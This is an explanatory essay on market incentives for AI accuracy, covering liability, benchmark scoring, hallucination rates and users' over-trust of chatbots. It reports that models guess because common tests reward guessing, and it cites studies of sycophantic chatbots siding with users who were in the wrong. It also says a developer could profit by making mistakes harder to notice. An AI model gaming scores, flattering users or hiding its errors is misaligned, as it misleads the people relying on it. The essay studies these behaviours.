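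Users often cannot compare products because they cannot see how accurate each one is. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out the consequences for used cars, where only the owner knows whether a car is a "lemon", or bad car. In a version of his example, the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $20,000. Buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does, so every car should change hands.

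But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. At $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average car on offer is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every lower price, so no cars are sold.

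Akerlof's more general point still applies to chatbots, even though their market has not collapsed and users learn something about a chatbot by using it. When buyers judge a product by the average for its type, sellers as a group get most of the reward for one seller's good quality. If one of five equal-sized developers prevents mistakes that were costing each of its users $5 a month, users who cannot tell which developer improved notice only that chatbots in general have become $1 a month better, and are willing to pay any of the five $1 a month more. The developer that made the improvement gets a fifth of the value it created, and its four rivals get the rest.

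Developers have even less reason to spend on safety if buyers don't notice improvements before they pay. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who pays for the accuracy she expects because she cannot see what the developer spent on it. The developer would get the same price if it spent nothing, so without liability it spends nothing, and the doctor correctly expects this. The model covers only a single sale, whereas a doctor who renews her subscription every year has a chance to learn how accurate the product is.

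To solve this problem, users would need test results for each product from a source they had reason to trust, not just information about the average risk.

### Users who misjudge the risk

Users of AI may be wrong about the average chatbot, unlike Akerlof's buyers, who are right about the average car. The subscriber, for example, guessed that mistakes cost her $5 a month when they cost her $40. According to De Chiara and colleagues, Llanes and Madio's *Business Strategy and Regulation of Generative AI Firms* (2024) analyses a market in which users may misperceive the risks of AI, and considers transparency rules and risk-management requirements as responses.

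The subscriber's mistake reduces λ. She notices an eighth of her losses, so if the developer halves them from $40 to $20, her guess falls from $5 to $2.50. She will pay $2.50 more for an improvement worth $20, so λ is one-eighth for her losses. If her guess is instead a fixed impression that chatbots are fairly safe, it won't change when the product improves, and λ is zero.

If users greatly overestimate a danger, the developer can profit by spending more on it than it deserves, perhaps while neglecting a less dramatic problem that causes more harm. So the argument that developers spend too little depends on whether users trust AI too much, which experiments can test.

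Suppose that prices reflect an eighth of users' losses and that outsiders recover a tenth of theirs. The developer then bears $7.50 of the $100 in losses through lower prices and $4 through compensation, so its overall λ is 11.5%.

### Companies that cannot pay

Even a court that always found the right company liable could not collect more than the company owned. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who may cause an accident and owe $100,000. He will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because that is the most he can pay. If he cares only about his average loss, his λ is 0.3. In the safety formula, a developer with that λ spends $55m on safety instead of $100m, and the harm is $183m.

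This leads the company to take too little care, and may also lead it to go ahead with something it should not do at all. Shavell imagines an electricity company with assets of $100m that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. In the invented AI example, a developer with a 4% share of the harm pays $20m for safety and $20m for its share, or $40m in total. It will launch any product that earns more than $40m before those costs. But even with the best possible care, the product would cost society $200m, so nobody should launch it if it is worth only $100m to all its users combined.

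How much a company spends on safety depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court required. Say the court requires $100m of safety spending, and the company has enough assets to pay for 30% of the harm. Under strict liability, it spends $55m on safety and expects to pay another $55m in damages, for a total of about $110m. Under negligence, it takes full care, because spending the required $100m is cheaper and leaves it owing nothing. But a company that can pay for only 4% of the harm would rather be negligent, because that costs it $40m instead of $100m. The negligence rule also loses its advantage if the court cannot tell how much care was enough, which is likely with a new technology.

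This problem is minor when the largest developers make ordinary mistakes. Anthropic could easily pay such claims from its cash, and its shareholders have far more to lose from a fall in the value of their shares. The problem is more serious for small deployers and for disasters so large that no company could pay for them. A start-up with $50,000 in the bank that offers medical advice through another company's model could pay only 1% of the cost of a $5m injury, so its λ is 1%.

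Insurance could cover the gap, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of insurance, 70% of his premium would cover losses he could not have paid without it. A government could make insurance compulsory, and Shavell found that this works well if insurers can see how careful each customer is and charge accordingly. If they cannot, the insured company no longer bears any of the loss and may take less care than before. An insurer could easily check whether an AI company tests its models, but it would be harder to judge how good the tests are.

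Governments could instead require a minimum level of assets. That would exclude some companies that should be allowed to operate, such as a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but is so unlikely to have an accident that its expected losses are only about $100,000. Shavell also suggests extending liability to a richer party that can control the risk. For the medical start-up, this might be the developer that supplied its model. Shavell (2005) later modelled compulsory insurance and minimum assets for individuals, and expected many of the conclusions to hold for firms.

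Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that neither compulsory testing nor regulatory approval is enough on its own. But when testing is cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability for developers comes close to the best outcome, even if developers cannot pay for all the damage.

### When businesses buy the model

Many people use AI through a deployer, which can usually judge a model better than they can. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market with one developer and several competing deployers. In Tsoy's example, the deployers are travel agencies whose chatbot may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty, and the developer loses nothing directly. Events happen in this order:

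1. The developer chooses how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the developer over the fee.
3. Each agency chooses how much to spend on further safety training with its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, in competition with one another.

Everyone looks ahead. When the developer chooses its spending, it knows how a safer model will affect the fees it can charge later.

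An agency's cost for each sale, leaving out the developer's fee, is a + b/n^β. Here *n* is the amount of useful safety data behind the model, and *a* is the cost that would remain with unlimited data. The extra cost of errors when there is very little data (n = 1) is *b*, and β measures how quickly more data reduces it. If a is $5, b is $4 and β is 0.5, each sale costs the agency $9 when n = 1, $7 when n = 4, $6 when n = 16 and $5.40 when n = 100. The harm A/s in the earlier formula falls in the same way, with β = 1. Tsoy gives the developer's data less weight than an agency's own, because general examples help less with the agency's particular work.

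Deployers pay for safer models because they bear the cost of accidents. If a safer model saves an agency $2 a booking, the agency can pay a higher fee and still save money. This gives the developer a commercial reason to prevent accidents it can't be sued for. If the developer does more to make the model safe, the agencies spend less on safety themselves, but never so much less that the final product becomes less safe.

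The developer may still spend too little, because it gets only part of the saving. Suppose $1m of its safety spending would save ten agencies $300,000 each. The total saving is $3m, so the spending is worthwhile. But if bargaining gives the developer 30% of the saving, it receives only $900,000 and does not spend the $1m. The agencies would pay it more if they acted together, but each bargains alone, after the developer has chosen its spending.

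A large developer has more to gain from safety work, because the same work benefits all its customers. With 40 agencies instead of ten, the saving would be $12m and the developer's share $3.6m, so it would do the work. With enough customers, the developer may do so much safety work that the deployers need to do none. Tsoy found that the developer invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed, because charging for every use makes deployers use the model less.

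Competition between deployers generally pushes their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profits. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is profit its rivals lose. But competition also reduces profits, and with them the reward for safety, so more competition can lower total safety spending.

A government can act on this market in several ways:

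- **Fines** for accidents raise b. Developers and deployers then spend more on safety and earn less.
- **Minimum standards** have no effect if companies already meet them. Tougher standards raise safety spending, whether they apply to the developer's model or to the deployers' products. A moderate standard for the developer can even raise the industry's profits, by making it do the work that deployers would have paid for together. If a standard is too strict, deployers may give up AI or the developer may leave the market.
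- **Subsidies** make safety work cheaper. They raise both safety spending and profits, but the public has to pay for them, unless the government recovers some of the money by taxing the companies.

A fine can also reduce spending on safety if more training cannot prevent most of the accidents, because it makes the business less profitable without making safety work much more rewarding. Tsoy also found that who pays first for an accident matters much less in this model than whether anyone in the chain pays. When an existing liability moves from deployers to the developer, the developer raises its fee and nothing else changes.

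Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari got a less encouraging result for rules on deployers, using a model with one developer and one deployer. They found that weak rules aimed mainly at the deployer can lead the developer to spend less on safety and leave the work to the deployer, as PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* reports. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler cost function and to the absence of competing deployers and explicit bargaining. Neither study tested its prediction on real companies, so a regulator has no strong reason to rely on either, and a rule that also covers the developer is a sensible precaution.

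Tsoy's results also depend on the assumptions that deployers are all alike, that AI changes their costs only slightly, and that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. The analysis covers minor errors but not catastrophes. The main version has a single developer, though Tsoy argues that rival developers would lower the fees without changing the amount of safety. A deployer that switches to a model anyone can download free loses the benefit of the developer's extra safety work, and its product is generally less safe.

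Two assumptions matter most for risk shifting. The first is that deployers know how safe the model is when they bargain over the fee. If they did not, the developer could not charge for its safety work, because deployers could not tell a safer model from a less safe one. The second is that the main measure of welfare excludes the harm that accidents do to consumers. When Tsoy includes that harm, the best level of safety spending usually rises if training can prevent most of the harm. If training cannot, the best level may fall, because safety spending makes the product cheaper, so more people buy it and suffer the remaining accidents. In either case, a customer's loss affects the companies' decisions only if it leads to fines or damages their reputation.

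### How far customers reward safety

The case for the market begins with the ways sellers overcome buyers' doubts. Akerlof himself listed several. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. A brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by refusing to buy anything else that carries it.

AI companies already use guarantees. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if anyone sued them for copyright infringement over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and also commit Microsoft to preventing infringement, because it must pay for any that occurs. The promise is probably the clearest sign that business buyers value protection enough for a seller to offer it. But it covers only paying customers and one kind of legal risk. Many developers also attach disclaimers to their products, which may have the opposite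 effect.

Repeat purchases can raise λ considerably. Suppose a subscriber brings in $10 a month after the cost of answering her questions and would otherwise stay for three more years, so she is worth $360 to the developer. If a mistake that costs her $100 makes her 10% more likely to cancel at once, the developer loses $36 on average. That makes λ 0.36 for her losses. In the earlier example, the developer would then spend $60m on safety and reduce the harm to $167m, which is not far from the ideal. But if she notices only one mistake in four, λ falls to 0.09, safety spending falls to $30m, and the harm doubles to $333m. A developer could also keep her subscription by making mistakes harder to notice, which would save it money without helping her.

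Large business customers are better at noticing faults. If Anthropic lost one of its five largest customers over unreliable work, it would lose roughly $850m a quarter, about 200 times what Meta owes Kaley. For many business uses, reliability is also a large part of what the customer is buying. A program that writes faulty code wastes an engineer's time, so a developer that wants to sell it has to reduce the faults even if it doesn't care about safety.

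Developers seem to lose some consumers too when people think they are careless. In an Australian survey described by the University of Queensland (2026), 32% of people said distrust of AI companies stops them using AI. Only privacy concerns were more common, at 57%. Bengio and colleagues similarly concluded that malfunctions and misuse can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI.

However, the Australians were describing AI companies in general. If they distrust all developers alike, a developer that becomes more careful wins back only part of the lost business, and its rivals get the rest. Survey answers are also a poor guide to what people buy. Neither the survey nor Microsoft's promise shows how much more customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, and without that figure nobody can say whether the true λ is closer to 4% or 40%.

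A developer's financial incentive to prevent mistakes is almost certainly stronger for some mistakes than for others. A bank can give each model 1,000 old contracts that its lawyers have already checked, count the errors, and buy from the developer whose model makes the fewest. A landlord who asks how much notice to give her tenant can't test the model this way, because she doesn't know the right answer.

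## Why models guess when they do not know

The chatbot that gave the landlord the wrong notice period could have *abstained*, which means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. Leading models abstain more than they did in early 2025, but they still guess often, partly because of how developers train and test them.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages of training. Some errors begin when a model learns from text. Many survive later training because the tests developers care about reward a lucky guess and give no credit for "I don't know".

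### Errors that begin in pretraining

In the first stage of training, *pretraining*, a developer trains the model on a huge body of text so that it produces similar text. The model learns to spell because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. If the date wasn't in the text, the model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. It still supplies a date, because sentences about birthdays nearly always contain one. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

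They also proved a lower limit on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species she has seen only once. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that her next sighting will be of a new species. Similarly, many one-off birthdays in the training data suggest that many others are missing from it.

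The full limit is

error rate ≥ f − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where *f* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, and pretraining tends to make it small. With f = 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the limit is about 18%.

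This limit holds even if every statement in the training data is true. Falsehoods in real data add errors. Some mistakes also occur because a model is poorly suited to the task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because language models process chunks of text instead of single letters. DeepSeek's R1 model, which spelled out the word before answering, correctly counted one.

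Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A program that answers only from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, also notes that models can abstain. Developers can teach them to do so in the second stage, *post-training*, which turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant.

### Tests that reward a guess

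Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. An ordinary test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model scores better by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

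A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for errors. If the model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure, an error should cost 3 points. The same guess then earns

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8,

which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. For any threshold *t*, the right penalty is t/(1 − t), because a model that is exactly *t* sure then expects to gain nothing by guessing. The penalty is 1 point at 50% and 9 points at 90%. A film recommendation needs hardly any penalty, while a drug dose might need a threshold of 99% and a penalty of 99 points.

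Developers use test scores to choose training data and methods, so how a test is scored affects the product. They also use the scores in advertising. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of Google's announcement of Gemini 3, whose headline figures included accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

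The same researchers tried a simple safeguard on four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table shows each model's results before and after the check. The shares of wrong answers and unanswered questions are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
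|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

With the check, all four models made far fewer errors but would have dropped on an ordinary leaderboard. If the leaderboard had deducted a point for each error, all four would have risen. The researchers therefore want existing tests to state their penalties in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it is not. But stating the penalty was not enough by itself. When the test deducted 3 or 9 points for each error, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by refusing every question.

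The experiment shows that ordinary scoring penalizes caution, but not how much of the guessing in real products comes from scoring. Blaming shared tests is also convenient for OpenAI, which employed three of the four researchers in 2025. OpenAI has also shown that a developer can resist the incentive to guess. Its older o4-mini model answered almost every SimpleQA question and got about 75% wrong, while a small GPT-5 model got about 26% wrong, according to The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*. The newer model was right slightly less often, so it must have declined about half the questions, and OpenAI released it despite the lower accuracy.

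### Whether users would accept "I don't know"

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that ChatGPT would be ruined as a business if it often declined to answer. If it said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, he expected people used to confident answers to leave quickly. His own evidence came from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings. He also argued that estimating uncertainty takes more computing power, because the system has to consider several possible answers. He thought the extra computing was worth paying for in fields such as medicine and finance, where errors are expensive, but not in a consumer chatbot.

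His argument is stronger because users always notice an abstention but often miss an error. Suppose people notice one wrong answer in four. In 100 SimpleQA questions, a user of Gemini 3 Pro without the check would notice 7 of its 28 errors and see one abstention, for a total of 8 failures. With the check, she would notice about 2 of its 9 errors and see 30 abstentions. The check cuts errors by about two-thirds, but she sees four times as many failures, so a developer that worries only about complaints would leave it out.

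The user herself may be better off with the check. She loses 10 right answers but avoids 19 wrong ones, so the check helps her if a wrong answer harms her more than about half as much as a right answer helps her. This is true of the landlord's question about notice, but probably not of a request for a film.

Sales figures are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Xing's prediction. Without any added check, Claude Opus 4.5 left 33% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, yet Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to September 2026. This is only weak evidence about consumers, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and its models improved in many other ways. SimpleQA is also full of obscure questions, such as which years a particular Mexican politician was vice-president, so someone who asks for help with a letter would get far fewer refusals.

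In OpenAI's own tests on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, 5.8% of replies from GPT-5.2 Thinking, released in December 2025, contained at least one major error, according to AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*. If a safeguard caught all of these replies and, as with Gemini 3 Pro, also blocked one good reply for every two bad ones, ChatGPT would decline roughly 9% of requests, well below the 30% that Xing feared.

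These figures don't measure how free users react to a third "I don't know" in one day. Anthropic seems to think that customers dislike refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes an optional setting that passes a question to an older model when Claude Fable 5 declines it under the company's safety policies. People's immediate reactions can also favour a worse product, as OpenAI learned from its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. But an unsure chatbot could do better than a bare refusal by asking the landlord where she lives and how long her tenant has been there, and then looking up the rule.

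Cost is a good reason not to triple-check every free answer, but it is a poor excuse for a model that never abstains, because a developer can train the model to abstain in its first answer, without extra runs. The check in the experiment runs the model three times for each question. For the developer that charges a subscriber $240 a year, checking every answer this way could raise the cost of serving her from $120 to $360 and wipe out its margin. Checking only the riskiest tenth would raise the cost to $144, leaving $96 per subscriber, and the company would need 125 million subscribers to break even instead of 100 million.

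### Error rates on closed questions

The clearest current figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Models answer hard factual questions about law, health, business, software, science and the humanities using only what they learned in training. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The percentage wrong in this table is the percentage right minus the net score.

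| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | No full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | About September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026, harder questions | 79% | 12% | 9% |

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the leading models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Its March figures are the best evidence that developers can reduce guessing directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many questions correctly as its predecessor, but its wrong answers fell by almost half because it abstained more. In April, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy but gave it a net score of only 20, against 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two Claude models improved mainly by knowing more. The share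 of wrong answers halved between the September results and the latest ones, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

The company's separate "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. Claude Fable 5.2 failed to get 21 of every 100 questions right and gave wrong answers to 12 of those, so its rate is about 57%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had not yet released in mid-November, has the lowest rate of any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. Its rate of 4.2% means that it answers at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly.

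Which of these two models is more useful depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon gets exactly 45% right. If each error loses 1 point, Claude scores 67 and Gemini about 43. At 3 points per error, Claude still leads, by 43 to 38. At 9 points, Claude scores −29 and Gemini 24. A student revising for a quiz would probably want Claude, but a pharmacist would want Gemini.

Developers use other tests in their own reports. When Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model a multilingual test of facts, the model was wrong 12.1% of the time and answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. The reduction was 37.3% in conversations that users had flagged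 for factual errors, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*.

Such figures are hard to compare across companies. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, said OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra did not always properly explain how the company ran its tests. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that OpenAI also corrected the model's scores on a health test 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the test wrongly.

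The subject of a question can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. *New sources of inaccuracy* reports a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references when asked about science with a broad consensus. But in research described by Randall (2026) in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, major models failed to answer 57% of financial questions correctly. That figure may include incomplete answers as well as false ones.

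### Search-assisted answers and long tasks

A model that can search the web can look up a fact, such as a stranger's birthday, instead of recalling it, so search removes many errors. According to *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post on the model's release, OpenAI's documentation listed an average hallucination rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and a lower rate with web browsing. AIgazine reported a rate of 5.8%, which is probably the figure with browsing.

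Search brings different mistakes, such as choosing a poor source, misreading a good one or missing a recent change. Models can make mistakes even when given the right document. The software company Vectara gives models a text to summarise and counts the summaries that add unsupported claims. In May 2026 the rate was 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*. When a search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

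In a study published in October 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing faults, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated facts. Only the 20% figure comes close to measuring hallucination, and all the models tested are now more than a year old.

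A newer British test had milder results. The fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports reliable answers to many of the questions, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about the most sensitive civic topics. But some gave outdated information as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, so a landlord in Scotland could easily be given the English rules on notice. When Full Fact (2026) asked about fake images and false claims circulating online, several models repeated the misinformation, in some cases after the charity had published a correction.

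Long tasks give a model more chances to fail. In the test that AIgazine described, about 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's individual claims were false. If errors were independent at that rate, a report with 10 claims would have an 8% chance of containing at least one, and a report with 100 claims would have a 55% chance. Real errors are not independent, because a wrong figure early in a task can make later results wrong too. Some errors can also be corrected along the way, as when a model that writes software runs the program and fixes what fails.

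Graders of long tasks can also be much stricter. Artificial Analysis runs a set of 120 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Clients would probably also object to a contract with one invented clause. A model that is right about 99% of individual facts could still fail many of these tasks.

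### Fewer errors per answer, more answers

Errors per question have fallen. On the closed questions, the share of wrong answers went from 40% for Gemini 3 Pro to 12% for Claude Fable 5.2, which was tested on a harder set. But the total number of errors also depends on how much people use the models.

The Gemini app's monthly users rose by about 54% in a year. If each person asked as many questions as before, errors per question would have to fall by 35% to keep total errors constant. The improvement from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro was 45%, which would have cut total errors by about 15%. But if each person also asked 50% more questions, total errors would have risen by about 27%.

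No public count of all chatbot errors exists, so nobody outside the companies can say whether the total has risen or fallen. Known harm has grown quickly in at least one field. Voss reported that a public tracker of US court cases with AI-fabricated citations grew from roughly 200 cases to 1,598 in the year to June 2026. Judges may have become better at spotting these citations, but lawyers also use AI tools more. Better models may encourage this use, because people give more important work to a tool that seldom seems to fail.

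## Why users trust answers more than they should

People give important work to a chatbot when they believe it is reliable, and they can believe it is much more accurate than it is. Suppose a chatbot answers 84% of a landlord's legal questions correctly, but she believes it gets 96% right. Her over-trust is 12 percentage points. A wrong answer costs her $200 on average, and looking up the rule herself takes $10 worth of time. An unchecked answer costs her an average of 16% of $200, or $32, so she should always check. She thinks it costs her 4% of $200, or $8, so she never does, and loses an extra $22 per question. Like the subscriber who underestimated her chatbot's mistakes, she will also pay less for a more accurate chatbot than it is worth to her.

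Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the company's podcast in June 2025 that people had "a very high degree of trust in ChatGPT". He found this interesting because AI hallucinates, and thought it should be "the tech that you don't trust that much".

### How well people can judge an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how accurate people think models are with how accurate they actually are. The researchers showed each of 301 Americans a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, because the researchers had included many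 on which the models had low confidence. Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on these questions.

Participants were also poor at telling which answers were wrong. With the models' ordinary explanations, they rated a right answer above a wrong one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

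People trusted answers more when the wording was more confident, believing "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. They also trusted long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, more than short ones, but the extra length didn't help them spot the errors.

All three models are now old. A more accurate model leaves less room for overestimates, so the average gap has probably narrowed on questions like these. People's difficulty in spotting wrong answers has probably changed less, because a newer model's errors are just as fluent.

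### What people do with a wrong answer

Over-trust does harm only when people act on it. Someone who does not know an answer can abstain, as a model can. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether a chatbot makes people less willing to abstain. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, and the table shows how often they did.

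| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live chatbot, no money at stake | 36% | 6% |
| Prepared AI answers, no money at stake | 44% | 3% |
| Money at stake, with a reminder before each question | 41% | 8% |
| Money at stake, AI answer shown automatically | 39% | 7% |

When people earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they consulted the AI less and gave more correct answers, but they still rarely declined to answer. In the experiment that also measured confidence, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% when no money was at stake, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76.

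The researchers picked questions the model would fail, so these figures don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Still, the experiments suggest that a guessing model is worse than its error rate alone indicates, because some people who accept its guesses would otherwise have said "I don't know" and done nothing or asked somebody else.

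In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71% of the puzzles it got right and 32% of those it got wrong. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80% of the time.

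The people with the chatbot were also more confident than those working alone, at 77% compared with 65%, and their confidence did not fall significantly when they received more bad answers. If the chatbot was right half the time, they solved about 51% of the puzzles, so they overrated themselves by about 26 points. But the people working alone overrated themselves by 19 points, so most of the overconfidence was present without the chatbot. In two further experiments, which brought the total to 1,372 people, combining payment with immediate feedback reduced the effect of bad advice but did not remove it. Time pressure did not remove it either.

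Expertise doesn't reliably protect people either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions some of them received. Those doctors' diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse than that of the doctors who received sound suggestions.

### Agreement and a friendly manner

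People also trust a chatbot more when it takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

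The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a disapproving one. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot thought they were more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. If people act on that preference, a developer that makes its chatbot more honest could lose customers.

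However, the 13% may overstate the reward for flattery. In an earlier version of the study by Cheng and colleagues, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. No group talked to a balanced chatbot, so some of the difference may reflect dislike of being scolded. Participants also reported only whether they intended to return, which is weaker evidence than a renewed subscription.

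Evidence is mixed on whether a chatbot's humanlike manner causes misplaced trust, as critics often claim. In another of these experiments, with 804 people, how far the advice swayed them depended on whether it agreed with them, and a warm and informal style had no significant effect.

People may even expect an AI to agree with them before they ask it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), 300 Americans made nine economic choices and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for accurate predictions. In one gamble, people staked an average of 32 tokens out of 100 and predicted that GPT-4o would stake 36, but it staked 12. In a game where two players could cooperate or betray each other, 57% of people cooperated and the average prediction for GPT-4o was 51%, but it cooperated 10% of the time.

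These people also projected their own tastes onto GPT-4o. Someone who staked ten tokens more than average in the gamble predicted that GPT-4o would stake about four more. People with more experience of AI made no better predictions. GPT-4o had no information about the people it was choosing for, so a user could avoid some of these errors by stating her preferences. But she has little reason to state them if she assumes the model already shares them.

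### Heavy use and dependence

Trust in a chatbot can also grow into emotional dependence, meaning that a person feels they need the chatbot and is distressed without it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

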